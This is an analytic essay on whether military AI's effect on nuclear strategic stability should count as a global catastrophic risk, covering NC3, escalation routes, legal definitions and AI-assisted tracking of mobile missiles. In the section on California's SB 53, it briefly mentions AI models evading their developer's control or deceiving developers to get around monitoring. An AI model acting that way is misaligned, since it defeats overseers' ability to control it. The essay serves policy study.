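# AI-Driven Strategic Instability as a Global Catastrophic Risk

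## Strategic stability and where AI enters it

Strategic stability is a condition in which rival nuclear states have little incentive to strike first or to race for new weapons. Strategic instability is the loss of that condition, which makes war more likely but does not itself kill anyone. Many analysts fear that military uses of artificial intelligence (AI) could cause it, for instance by rushing leaders or by making a rival's missiles easier to find. Because a large nuclear war could kill people across much of the world, researchers who study global catastrophic risks (risks of severe harm on that scale) now also study military AI. Whether AI-driven instability should be listed as a separate global catastrophic risk, or only as something that raises the risk of nuclear war, depends partly on facts about weapons and crises and partly on how one draws up the list.

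### What stability means

In 1990, the United States and the Soviet Union took strategic stability to mean that no country had a reason to use nuclear weapons first (Carnegie Endowment, 2019). In common usage, which Kurita follows in *Revisiting Strategic Stability*, two rivals are stable when neither gains by launching first in a crisis and neither gains by enlarging its arsenal. Analysts call the first condition *crisis stability* and the second *arms-race stability*. A state can strengthen one while weakening the other. For example, building more missile submarines may set off an arms race but make the next crisis calmer, because submarines at sea are hard to destroy.

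Some writers use the term much more broadly, but the Carnegie Endowment (2013) observed that those who want to redefine it have never agreed on a replacement. The narrow sense is useful because one can ask whether a particular weapon or sensor gives either side a reason to fire first. Stability in this sense also guarantees less than the word suggests. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) points out that war can still occur under a stable balance, but only because somebody wanted it.

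The usual explanation for why nuclear rivals leave each other alone is that each could retaliate after absorbing a first strike. Strategists call this ability a second-strike capability. Albert Wohlstetter and Thomas Schelling worked out much of the reasoning in the late 1950s, and a simplified version fits in one line. Suppose a leader expects to lose *F* by striking first, *W* by being struck first, and nothing if neither side fires. Let *p* be the chance, in that leader's mind, that the rival is about to strike. Waiting then costs *pW* on average and striking costs *F* for certain, so striking first looks better only when

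*p* > *F*/*W*.

If a surprise attack could destroy nearly all the rival's weapons, *F* might be a tenth of *W*, and a one-in-ten suspicion of an incoming attack would be enough to make firing look sensible. If most of the rival's warheads would survive, *F* is almost as large as *W*, and the leader would have to be nearly certain of an incoming attack for striking to make sense. Real leaders do not make this calculation, and most would recoil from starting a nuclear war whatever the result. Still, the calculation helps separate two kinds of damage that AI might do. Better surveillance could lower *F*/*W* by exposing forces that now survive by hiding, and false or hurried information could raise *p*.

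A state's belief that its nuclear forces are vulnerable can cause instability even if the belief is wrong. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, the retired US Air Force general Shanahan (2025) argues that a state has more reason to pre-empt if it loses confidence in its ability to retaliate. Shanahan adds that even the impression that a rival is handing nuclear decisions to machines could be destabilising.

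### From sensor to launch order

Missiles that survive an attack can deter only if launch orders can reach them. Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the sensors, links, procedures and people that warn of attack and carry launch orders. American NC3 is the best documented. It grew piecemeal over seventy years, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) estimates that it comprises about 250 separate systems.

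When a missile lifts off, infrared satellites detect the heat of its engines within minutes. Ground radars in places such as Alaska, Greenland and Britain then track it through the middle of its flight (Cortino and Murphy, 2026, *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*). A warning system combines the satellite and radar data to assess whether an attack is under way. The two kinds of sensor work by different physical principles so that a fault in one, such as a false infrared reading caused by sunlight, should not show up in the other.

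If the warning looks real, the president joins an emergency conference with the defence secretary, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024). The president may take advice but alone has the authority to order nuclear use, and the advisers must then transmit the order. It goes to missile silos, bombers and submarines as an Emergency Action Message, which aircraft can relay if an attack has wrecked the command posts on the ground. An intercontinental missile can travel from Russia to the United States in under thirty minutes, so all of this must happen within that time for the president to respond before the warheads land. Shanahan notes that leaders might have days or weeks in other kinds of crisis.

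American planners hold the system to a requirement they call "always/never." Weapons must always work when the president orders their use and must never go off by accident or without that order. These demands conflict, as Cortino and Murphy acknowledge, because measures that make a launch faster and more certain under attack tend to remove the checks that would stop a mistaken one.

### Four routes to nuclear war

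Escalation is *intentional* when a leader orders nuclear use with a broadly correct view of the situation. For example, a government losing a conventional war might fire one nuclear weapon to halt the enemy's advance.

*Inadvertent* escalation happens when a state misreads events. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles. The watch officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the warning was false and told his superiors it was a malfunction. Horowitz treats the episode as the best-known case of a machine error that nearly caused a nuclear war, though nobody can know what Petrov's superiors would have done if he had reported an attack.

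Escalation is *accidental* when equipment or an organisation fails and causes a step that no leader properly decided on. The closest examples involve conventional weapons. In 2003, crews of American Patriot missile batteries fired on friendly aircraft because they trusted a tracking system that had misidentified the planes. If the aircraft had belonged to a nuclear-armed rival, the United States would have attacked that rival without anyone in Washington choosing to.

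In *catalytic* escalation, a third party sets off a war between two states. The example here has to be hypothetical. During a crisis, a hostile government or an armed group feeds false launch data into one country's warning system, and that country strikes the rival it thinks is attacking. Horowitz lists this kind of third-party deception among the possible weaknesses of warning software.

The categories overlap in practice. A sensor fault that falsely shows incoming missiles is a technical accident, but it becomes inadvertent escalation if a leader believes the warning and responds militarily.

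### Where armed forces use AI in late 2026

Militaries use AI heavily in conventional work and, as far as public evidence goes, only marginally in nuclear operations. The defence analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Depp told War on the Rocks in June 2026 that nuclear AI was "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. The department was concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work, and had used AI for intelligence and planning in the war with Iran. The nuclear use they named was cybersecurity for NC3.

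Conventional military use of AI is already large. US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a strategy in January 2026 to speed AI into military missions, and the department later counted more than 1.3 million personnel who had used its generative AI platform within five months (TechRadar, *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials*). China's armed forces are also buying AI. *China’s Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) uses thousands of Chinese military procurement requests from 2023 and 2024 to examine what the army wanted from AI in command, surveillance and targeting. A request does not mean that a working system exists, and analysts quoted in Military Times' *Outpaced by the US, China’s military places selective bets on artificial intelligence* (2026) think Beijing is choosing its projects carefully and does not expect to match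 the United States soon.

Accounts conflict on whether AI is already part of NC3. Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence of any nuclear state intending to put AI directly into NC3. Six months later, participants in a roundtable that produced the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) assumed that AI was already in some NC3 components. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) describes the American, Chinese and Russian militaries as racing to bring AI into nuclear command systems, though it is an editorial and identifies no particular system. Much of the disagreement probably comes from different definitions of NC3. If the term includes targeting, AI is already in use, because American image analysts sort satellite pictures with machine learning and planners use those pictures to choose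 targets for both nuclear and conventional weapons. A definition limited to warning displays and the launch order would suggest that AI has not been added, or not yet. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes existing American warning systems as semi-automated and says the question of adding AI is arising now because the United States is modernising them.

Austin Long, a nuclear specialist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote a background paper for the same roundtable. The Pentagon divides nuclear command into five functions, and Long asked how risky AI would be in each rather than posing an all-or-nothing question.

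| Function | What it covers | Possible or present use of AI | Long's view of the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situation monitoring | Warning of attack, watching rival forces | Combining sensor data with records of past launches | Modest beside the false-alarm risk of today's systems |
| Decision-making | Consultation over nuclear use | Anything from quicker reference material to software that recommends a course of action | Grows with each step towards an AI adviser; extreme if software decides alone |
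| Planning | Preparing and revising attack options | Sorting satellite images, plotting bomber routes | On the lower side |
| Force management | Training, supply, maintenance | Predicting which parts will fail | Low |
| Force direction | Sending and carrying out orders | Rerouting messages, reassigning weapons to targets | Low for messages, high for reassigning weapons during an attack |

These are one expert's judgements and are not based on any test, but they show why a single figure for "AI in nuclear command" would mean little. Governments have so far concentrated on the most extreme case, and several have pledged that humans will keep making the launch decision.

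Conventional military uses of AI can also lead to a confrontation with a nuclear-armed rival without involving NC3. In September 2026, CNN reported that US forces in the Middle East had come close to boarding a Chinese ship earlier in the year because an intelligence report said it was carrying nuclear weapons-related components. TechRadar reported that an analyst had used a chatbot to interpret information about the cargo, then used AI again to format the result as a standard intelligence report. Armed personnel were preparing and aircraft were already in support when officials checked the underlying material and found that the identification was false. *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (The Straits Times, 2026) attributes the story to four anonymous sources, and a boarding at sea is far short of a nuclear exchange. Still, the incident illustrates the inadvertent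 route with a present-day AI system. The second use of AI probably added to the harm, because readers have less reason to doubt a guess when it is presented as a finished report.

Nobody has measured how much all this has changed the danger of nuclear war. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Lin (2025) found several hundred publications on the subject since 2022, most of them worried about stability and about accidental or inadvertent escalation. Lin left out work by or about the US military, so the tally leans towards critics, and in any case a count of opinions is no substitute for evidence. Horowitz thinks the integration of AI into nuclear forces is at too early a stage to judge empirically. Horowitz predicts that states confident of their second strike will take fewer chances with AI, while those that feel exposed, such as North Korea or perhaps Pakistan, will find automation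 more tempting. This prediction could be tested over time.

Armed forces are adopting AI as the agreements that restrained nuclear competition fall away. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026 with nothing to replace it. In May, the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without an agreed document. Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, lists these failures alongside several military build-ups. China is enlarging its nuclear forces and tested a missile over the Pacific in July, and France announced in March that it would increase its arsenal. The United States is expanding its missile defences, which a rival may see as a threat to its ability to retaliate. India and Pakistan, both nuclear-armed, fought for several days in May 2025. A rise in nuclear danger during these years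 could therefore have several causes besides AI, and attributing part of it to AI requires separating AI's effect from theirs.

### The argument in four premises

In *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023) found that earlier research on global catastrophic risk had mostly overlooked present-day and near-term military AI systems. They judged that autonomous weapons were unlikely to cause a global catastrophe by themselves in the near term, and that AI in or around nuclear forces had much more potential to do so. Classifying AI-driven strategic instability as a global catastrophic risk on the basis of that judgement requires four premises.

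1. **AI makes first use of nuclear weapons more likely.** This concerns the net effect. AI might also catch false alarms or help retaliatory forces survive, which is why Scharre and Depp, in CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (2024), thought that careful use could lower nuclear risk. A list of ways in which AI could go wrong does not establish the premise.

2. **First use could grow to global scale.** One nuclear explosion would be a horror, but it could fall short of a global catastrophe on most definitions. Something has to carry the war from the first weapon to many, or from the blast zones to the rest of the world.

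3. **AI's contribution is large enough to matter.** Suppose AI raised the yearly chance of nuclear war from 1 in 100 to 1.01 in 100. It would then have made nuclear war more likely, and few people would reorder their priorities because of it.

4. **A contribution of that kind earns a place among global catastrophic risks.** No fact about missiles or software can settle this one. A person could accept everything above it and still file AI under nuclear war as a risk factor, meaning a condition that makes a catastrophe likelier or worse without being the catastrophe.

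## What counts as a global catastrophe, and whether instability can be one

Most definitions of a global catastrophe are suited to events that cause deaths, such as asteroid impacts, pandemics and nuclear wars. Strategic instability is a condition that can last for decades without killing anyone, so by nearly every published definition it is not itself a catastrophe. It is harder to decide whether to call it a pathway to a catastrophe or a risk factor for one.

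### How many deaths, and where

Later writers usually take their threshold for a global catastrophe from *Global Catastrophic Risks*, the 2008 essay collection edited by Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković. According to the Future of Humanity Institute's page on the book, the damage must be serious and global in scale. An earthquake that killed 10,000 people or did $10 billion of damage would not qualify. An influenza pandemic that killed 10 million people or cost $10 trillion would, even if it spared some region of the world. Bostrom and Ćirković saw no need to fix a cut-off between those two points. Baum (2009), in a review of the book, was less careful and gave roughly 10 million deaths or $10 trillion as the definition. The range between the two points matters for nuclear weapons because a nuclear war could easily kill between 10,000 and 10 million people.

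For this reason, Maas and colleagues wanted a firmer threshold. They point out that the exact number hardly matters for a hazard that would kill hundreds of millions if it happened at all, but it does matter for weapons, where the projected toll is sometimes hundreds of thousands or a few million. Their working definition is an event, or a series of directly connected events, that kills at least one million people across at least several regions of the world within minutes to several years. They concede that any such number is contestable. A series of connected events can presumably include a famine that follows a war. The time limit excludes harm that builds up over generations, and the regional condition excludes a slaughter confined to one country, however large.

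Studies that ask forecasters for probabilities set the threshold for a catastrophe at either 10 million deaths or the death of a tenth of humanity, now over 800 million people. A war that killed 20 million would count as a global catastrophe for Maas and colleagues, but not in a study that uses the higher threshold. Two people who disagree about whether AI in nuclear forces poses a "catastrophic" risk may be thinking of wars of different sizes.

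### What two laws cover

The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, now part of the U.S. Code (2022), defines global catastrophic risk without a numerical threshold, as the risk of "events or incidents" that would significantly harm or set back human civilisation at the global scale. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), a study from the research organisation RAND, uses almost the same wording and also refers to incidents. Instability between states is neither an event nor an incident. On a plain reading of these definitions, a war could be the catastrophe, and instability is one reason the risk of war is higher.

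The Act also has a looser term, "global catastrophic and existential threats," which covers threats that may lead to the systemic failure or destruction of critical infrastructure, or to significant harm to civilisation. Congress gave nuclear war as an example and, separately, intentional or accidental threats from the use and development of emerging technologies. Software that gave a president a false warning of attack would easily fit that description. A general loss of confidence between nuclear rivals fits it less well, though a lawyer could argue that it qualifies.

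The Act requires the Secretary of Homeland Security to report to Congress on these dangers every ten years. The U.S. Code requires each report to include a comprehensive list of threats, including very unlikely ones, and to explain the key factors that affect their likelihood. AI-driven instability could therefore appear in the report whether the Secretary classified it as a threat or as a factor that affects the likelihood of other threats.

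California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, regulates the developers of the most powerful AI models. Its threshold is tiny by comparison, but its scope is narrow. In the text that AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will "materially contribute" to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing at least one of the following:

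- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

Most ways AI could lead to nuclear war fall outside this definition. The law exempts lawful activity of the federal government, which would normally include an American officer's use of a chatbot in a crisis. It also applies only to general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, so it is unlikely to cover specialised warning software. Two unusual cases might qualify. If a model broke into a nuclear command network, that could count as an unsupervised cyberattack if no human was overseeing it, and a resulting war would far exceed the threshold. A model that advised a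 foreign government on a launch might, on a very literal reading, be giving expert help in the release of a nuclear weapon, though the legislators presumably wrote that clause with terrorists in mind.

SB 53 still offers a useful way to assign responsibility for a partial cause. Under the law, an AI model needs only to contribute materially to the harm. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* contrasts this with New York's RAISE Act, then still a bill, which would have required the harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. AI in nuclear forces could meet California's standard but not New York's, because even reckless use of it would probably not lead to war.

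| Definition | Harm that clearly qualifies | Other conditions | Does instability between states fall within it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom and Ćirković | 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in losses | Global scale; no exact lower limit | Not by deaths; arguably by cost |
| Maas and colleagues | 1 million deaths | Several regions; minutes to several years | No, though a war that it caused could |
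| Forecasting studies, lower bar | 10 million deaths | Varies by study | No, though a large war could |
| Forecasting studies, higher bar | A tenth of humanity, over 800 million deaths | Varies by study | No, and few wars would |
| US Act of 2022, "risk" | Significant harm or setback to civilisation | Events or incidents; global scale | No |
| US Act of 2022, "threats" | Systemic failure of critical infrastructure, or significant harm to civilisation | The threat may have any likelihood | Arguably, where a new technology is the source |
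| California's SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage | One incident; a frontier model; listed conduct | No, and few AI-caused wars would |

### Catastrophe, pathway or risk factor

People who call AI-driven instability a global catastrophic risk may be making any of three claims, and the evidence needed for each is different.

Calling instability a global catastrophic risk may mean that instability *is* a catastrophe. Definitions based on the number of deaths rule this out, but philosophers have considered others. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, discusses whether to define an existential catastrophe, roughly the ruin of humanity's whole future, *ex post* or *ex ante*. An ex post definition depends on how things actually turn out, while an ex ante definition depends on humanity's prospects at the time. Under an ex ante definition,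 an event that wrecked those prospects could be a catastrophe even if good luck later saved everyone. If raising a risk can itself be a catastrophe, instability might be one.

To count as a catastrophe on this definition, instability would have to make a ruinous war close to certain. Suppose a nuclear war would destroy half the value of humanity's future, and instability doubled the chance of such a war this century from 10 to 20 per cent. The expected value of the future would fall from 95 to 90 per cent of what it would be with no risk of war. That would be a terrible loss, and worth great effort to prevent, but it is only about a twentieth of the future's expected value before instability raised the risk.

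Others mean that instability is one stage of a *pathway*, a sequence of steps that ends in mass death. The probability of a pathway is the product of the probabilities of its steps, each calculated on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a one-in-ten chance that AI produces a false warning during a crisis, a one-in-ten chance that leaders believe it and fire, and a one-in-five chance that the exchange then grows to kill millions. The pathway then has a probability of 1 in 500. If the false warning were certain, the probability would rise only to 1 in 50. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, make the general point that evidence for one step does not automatically support the entire pathway. Much writing on AI and nuclear weapons concentrates on the first step, where there are systems to examine, and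 covers the later ones much less.

The remaining possibility is that instability is a *risk factor*, which is a claim about the total. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, gave the idea its best-known form in the 2020 book *The Precipice*. An existential risk, for Ord, is a risk that destroys humanity's long-term potential, whether by extinction or by a collapse with no recovery. An *existential risk factor* is something that raises the probability of such an outcome. In symbols, *F* is a risk factor for a catastrophe *X* if

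P(*X* | *F*) > P(*X* | not *F*).

War between great powers is the standard example. It might kill tens of millions and still leave humanity able to recover, but it could also speed up the development of worse weapons and end cooperation against other dangers.

Applying Ord's term to global catastrophes means changing *X*, which can change how large a risk factor something is. A nuclear war that killed 50 million people, after which the world recovered, would be a global catastrophe on most definitions but not an existential one. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that a regional war, or even an unprecedented global disaster, does not automatically mean extinction. AI-driven instability could therefore be a large risk factor for global catastrophe but a small one for existential catastrophe.

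Either the pathway claim or the risk-factor claim can be established without the other. Doctors established that smoking causes lung cancer well before anyone could describe the damage to cells in detail. The reverse case is a bigger problem for the literature on AI and nuclear weapons, because a pathway from an AI error to a nuclear war can be realistic even if AI lowers the total risk by catching other false alarms. Showing that AI is a risk factor requires comparing the total risk with and without it.

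### Risks with no culprit and no malfunction

Ord's term describes a cause's effect on a probability, but not what kind of cause it is. People usually sort the dangers of AI into two kinds, accidents, where a system does something its makers did not intend, and misuse, where somebody uses it to do harm. In a 2019 essay for Lawfare, Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe argued that both categories direct attention to the last step before the harm and miss what they called *structural* risk, in which a technology changes the situation that people and states are in.

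AI that could interpret ocean data well enough to track a rival's missile submarines would weaken crisis stability, even if the software worked as designed and the navy using it wanted it only for defence. Maas and colleagues cite Zwetsloot and Dafoe on this kind of instability, in which insecure states feel pressure to escalate pre-emptively in times of unrest.

A structural risk therefore differs from a risk factor, although AI that tracked submarines could be both. An AI system that mistook a flock of birds for missiles would also be a risk factor, but the risk would be accidental rather than structural. Better testing might prevent that mistake, but it would only make the submarine tracker more accurate and so more threatening. If most of AI's effect on nuclear risk is structural, efforts to make military AI more reliable will do less good than their supporters hope.

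### Why Maas and co-authors chose "contributor"

Maas and colleagues use the word "contributor" in the title of their chapter because they reason that a technology must at some point have lethal effects to pose a global catastrophic risk, and they doubt that autonomous weapons will soon be lethal enough. That leaves AI acting through weapons that are already lethal enough, such as nuclear weapons, where it only has to change the likelihood that somebody uses them.

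They describe six channels for this. A state could hand launch or targeting decisions to software. AI could speed up a conflict until leaders have too little time to decide. It could cause failures in systems that nuclear forces depend on, such as electrical grids. It could spread falsehoods during a crisis, or give attackers better tools for breaking into command networks. It could also unsettle the strategic balance, for instance by making hidden forces easier to find.

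How much AI contributes to the risk through any channel depends on things that have little to do with AI. Maas and colleagues name the posture of a country's nuclear forces, the age of its command systems and their exposure to cyberattack, its government's willingness to deploy AI prematurely, whether rivals are talking to each other, and luck. The same software could be nearly harmless in one country and dangerous in another, which is a good reason not to describe "military AI" as carrying a fixed amount of risk. Maas and colleagues therefore conclude that not all military applications of AI qualify as global catastrophic risks.

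However, they describe the nuclear case inconsistently. They introduce it as a second way in which military AI could become a global catastrophic risk, but elsewhere they treat military AI as a contributor to a risk that already exists. "Contributor" fits their argument better, because without nuclear weapons the six channels would lead at worst to a conventional war. Nuclear war was possible for decades before modern AI and would remain possible if every armed force stopped using AI.

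Nuclear warheads do not kill anyone until a person decides to launch or a system fails, so a defender of the stronger label could argue that the decision is as necessary to the catastrophe as the weapon. This is true, but it supports listing *nuclear war*, which includes both, rather than singling out one of the many things that can affect the decision. The six channels also do not show how much AI contributes to the risk. Neither does the word "contributor," which would be accurate whether AI raised the risk of nuclear war by half or by a thousandth.

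### The counterfactual test

The natural way to express the size of the contribution is as a difference:

*AI's contribution* = P(catastrophe with the AI uses in question) − P(catastrophe without them).

Both probabilities must refer to the same period and the same threshold. If the difference is negative, the AI uses make the world safer. Dividing the probabilities instead gives the relative risk, which is useful for comparing studies but hides how large the danger was to begin with. The relative risk is two whether the probability rises from one in a million to two in a million or from one in ten to two in ten.

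The hard part is deciding what "without them" means. Nuclear forces used automation long before modern AI, so the comparison is with older software and tired human watch officers, both of which have made serious mistakes. The result also depends on which uses of AI are removed. Removing AI from one country's warning system while its rival keeps AI for hunting submarines could have the opposite effect from removing both.

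Comparing real countries that use AI with those that don't could overstate how much danger it adds. If Horowitz is right that exposed states will find automation more tempting, AI will appear most often where nuclear danger is already high, and a simple comparison would attribute that existing danger to AI. Revisiting the risks in *The Precipice*, Ord draws a related distinction between changes in a risk and changes in what people know about it. Cutting emissions changed the risk from climate change, whereas learning that the climate was less sensitive to emissions than feared changed only people's knowledge of that risk. Similarly, learning that a state has automated part of its nuclear command might be evidence that its leaders were already frightened. The counterfactual test is to compare what would happen with and without the AI if everything else stayed the same.

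The test is also awkward because the contributions of different causes need not add up to the total. An example, again with invented numbers, is a decade in which both AI and the end of arms control might matter.

| | Arms control in force | Arms control expired |
|---|---|---|
| Without the AI uses | 1.0% | 1.2% |
| With the AI uses | 1.1% | 1.8% |

In the scenario with both AI and the loss of arms control, removing AI would lower the chance of catastrophe by 0.6 percentage points, and restoring arms control would lower it by 0.7. These reductions add up to 1.3 points, although the two causes together raised the risk by only 0.8. Part of the risk arises only when both causes are present, and the sum counts that part twice because removing either cause eliminates it. The share of nuclear risk "due to AI" therefore depends on what else has changed.

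### Counting the same deaths twice

A sceptic may object that listing AI-driven instability separately from nuclear war counts the same deaths twice, because the victims of a nuclear war started by an AI error would already be counted under nuclear war. Suppose a list puts the chance of nuclear war this century at 10 per cent, and the chance that AI-driven instability causes a catastrophe, always through nuclear war, at 2 per cent. A reader who added the entries would get 12 per cent, but the correct total is 10 per cent because that figure already includes the 2 per cent.

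The objection is correct about the arithmetic, but governments and charities also use such lists to decide what to prevent, and AI-related causes of nuclear war may need different remedies from the others. Rules on testing and labelling AI output might stop a chatbot's guess from reaching commanders as a finished intelligence report, while a treaty that cut the number of warheads would not. An official whose only heading was "nuclear war" could easily overlook such rules.

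Public health has long handled this problem by counting causes of death separately from risk factors. Statisticians assign each death to one underlying cause, such as lung cancer, so the figures add up to the total number of deaths. They separately estimate how many deaths are due to smoking, alcohol or high blood pressure. These estimates overlap, so nobody expects them to add up to the total. A list of global catastrophic risks could work the same way, with nuclear war among the events and AI-driven instability among the factors. The American law already takes this approach, since it requires both a list of threats and an account of what affects their likelihood.

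Some published lists mix the two. *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026*, the Global Challenges Foundation's report on the greatest threats to humanity, lists "AI in military decision-making" as Risk 4. In that chapter, Garcia (2026) identifies the integration of AI into nuclear command as the gravest danger, which is the case the double-counting objection is about. But Garcia also covers violations of the laws of war, the difficulty of holding anyone responsible for a machine's decision, and a lower threshold for starting conflicts of any kind. An entry under nuclear war would leave out most of this. Some of these problems would also cause fewer than a million deaths, so the heading makes more sense as a guide to policy than as an item in a count of catastrophes.

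The reply from prevention would justify too many entries. Hypersonic missiles, missile defences, expired treaties and reckless leaders also raise the risk of nuclear war, and each has its own remedies. If each got a separate entry, the list would include everything that worries strategists. The remedies also overlap more than the reply suggests. Giving leaders more time to decide, for example, would protect against false alarms caused by AI, a faulty satellite or a misread radar screen. AI should have a separate entry among the factors if it contributes a lot to the risk and if some of the measures against it would not be taken under any other heading. To be listed among the events, it would also have to cause deaths that no existing entry covers.

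### Five hard cases

If a false alarm brings two countries close to nuclear war and somebody stops it in time, nobody dies, so the near miss is not a catastrophe on any ex post definition. Counting expected deaths could make it one, which would be strange when nobody died. Suppose the chance of full-scale war was one in ten, and the war would have killed 100 million people. The expected toll was then 10 million, which equals Bostrom and Ćirković's figure. It is better to treat a near miss as evidence about risk. California's legislators did something similar on a much smaller scale in SB 53. Under AGORA's text of the law, a developer must report a model that deceives it to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, if the behaviour shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, even if no harm has occurred.

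The nuclear destruction of one city would not meet Maas and colleagues' definition of a global catastrophe. The bomb dropped on Hiroshima killed at least 140,000 people, and they note that a single weapon today could kill hundreds of thousands, which is still below their threshold. Even a large bomb on a city of twenty million, which might kill more than a million people, would fail their condition that the deaths span several regions. Bostrom and Ćirković's definition leaves the case undecided. Excluding it means that the harm would be local unless retaliation, economic collapse or something else spread it. The exclusion is not a judgment about how much anyone should do to prevent such an attack.

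If India and Pakistan fought a nuclear war that killed 20 million people, all of them in South Asia, Baum's short version of the threshold would make it a global catastrophe. Maas and colleagues' definition would exclude it because the deaths would all be in one region, even though the toll would be twenty times their minimum. That would change if smoke from burning cities damaged harvests elsewhere. Maas and colleagues cite an estimate that a war with 100 weapons could put as many as two billion people at risk of starvation, though they acknowledge dissent over the climate models. Whether the war counts under their definition therefore depends on how the smoke affects the climate and food supplies, even though AI's part in starting it would be the same either way.

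A conventional war between great powers is the strongest example of a catastrophe that a list of risks might otherwise miss. The Second World War killed about 75 million people, nearly all of them without nuclear weapons. A similar war would easily pass the thresholds of one million and ten million deaths, but it would not kill a tenth of humanity, since 75 million was about 3 per cent of the world's population at the time. If AI helped to cause a war between nuclear powers that stayed conventional, the deaths would not be counted under nuclear war, and the double-counting objection would fail unless the list also had an entry for great-power war. AI would still be only a contributing cause, since people would die from shells, bombs and hunger.

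Decades of heightened alert with no war would be instability without the deaths, so they might meet only the economic threshold. If rivals spent an extra $500 billion a year on weapons because they trusted each other less, the cost would reach $10 trillion in twenty years. This could arguably count as a global loss of the required size, but that seems a stretch because the governments would have chosen the spending and much of it would go to wages and factories, whereas Bostrom and Ćirković were describing the damage from a disaster.

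Instability can add real risk over decades even if no war follows. Suppose it raised the yearly chance of nuclear war from 1 to 1.5 per cent for thirty years. The chance of at least one war over those years would rise from about 26 to about 36 per cent. The most likely outcome would still be no war, and historians might then conclude that the alarm had been exaggerated.

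## Whether AI could make nuclear forces vulnerable to a first strike

AI could raise the yearly chance of nuclear war most directly by making a government believe it could strike first and survive. A government that could find and destroy nearly all of a rival's nuclear weapons would have less retaliation to fear, and the rival would know this. Whether AI can make this possible depends partly on physics and geography, which determine how well launchers and submarines can hide, and partly on how much each side trusts its software's detections.

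### The incentive to strike first

Let *L₁* be what a leader loses to retaliation after striking first, and *L₂* what the leader loses by waiting and being struck. (The simpler calculation earlier called these *F* and *W*.) If *p* is the chance, in the leader's mind, that the rival will attack, striking first brings the smaller expected loss only when

*p* > *L₁*/*L₂*.

If *L₂* is 100 and most of the rival's warheads would survive a first strike, *L₁* might be 95, and the leader would have to be more than 95 per cent sure that the rival would attack before striking first made sense. If AI helped the leader's side find enough launchers to cut *L₁* to 60, the threshold would fall to 60 per cent. The table shows the expected losses in a calm period and in a severe crisis, using invented values of *p*.

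| | Loss from waiting | Loss from striking if *L₁* = 95 | Loss from striking if *L₁* = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm period, *p* = 1% | 1 | 95 | 60 |
| Severe crisis, *p* = 70% | 70 | 95 | 60 |

Striking has a lower expected loss than waiting only in the crisis, and only after *L₁* has fallen. In the calm period, the fall in *L₁* doesn't change which option is better, because a suspicion of 1 per cent is far below either threshold. Better missile tracking would therefore make severe crises more dangerous but have little effect in calm periods.

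Even 60 per cent is a high threshold, since the leader would have to think an attack more likely than not. Leaders also have moral and political reasons not to start a nuclear war. If those reasons weighed as much as a loss of 30, the threshold in the example would rise from 60 back to 90 per cent.

*L₁* depends on how many warheads reach their targets after the first strike. A rough formula is

arriving warheads = *N* × *s* × *c* × (1 − *d*),

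where *N* is the size of the rival's arsenal, *s* the share that survives, *c* the chance that launch orders get through, and *d* the share that missile defences stop. With 300 warheads, a tenth surviving, an 80 per cent chance of communication and a defence that stops a quarter, 18 would arrive on average. Each term corresponds to a way of undermining retaliation that Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, described to 80,000 Hours in 2026. An attacker could destroy the weapons, cut the command network or intercept the missiles. Winter-Levy and Lalwani had already written a *Foreign Affairs* essay asking whether AI would end mutual assured destruction, the condition in which any all-out attack brings a retaliation that destroys the attacker too.

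Strategists disagree about how much *L₁* falls when *s* does. Winter-Levy described one view, dominant among academics, that destroying 90 per cent of Russia's or China's weapons would achieve little because the remaining tenth would still devastate the United States. The other view, long part of American policy, is that partial success is worth having because losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. The second view gives more reason to worry about AI, since it implies that even an imperfect improvement in tracking lowers *L₁*.

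### Mobile missiles

Russia and China carry many of their land-based missiles on large trucks that drive between hiding places, while missiles in silos can rely only on thick concrete. Lieber and Press (2017) argued that concrete now protects missiles less well because weapons are more accurate, and that hiding them is harder because remote sensing has improved. In the late 1980s, an American research project called the Survivable Adaptive Planning Experiment tried to use the AI of the time to turn reconnaissance data into plans for bombing Soviet mobile missiles. FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) argues that the United States and others are increasingly able to find and attack nuclear deterrents even when they move.

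AI suits part of this task well. Winter-Levy said that the United States probably collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can read, and that China parades its launchers through Beijing, which provides pictures for training recognition software. Software that combined images with signals and known driving habits could shrink the area an attacker had to search, and therefore bomb, perhaps by orders of magnitude.

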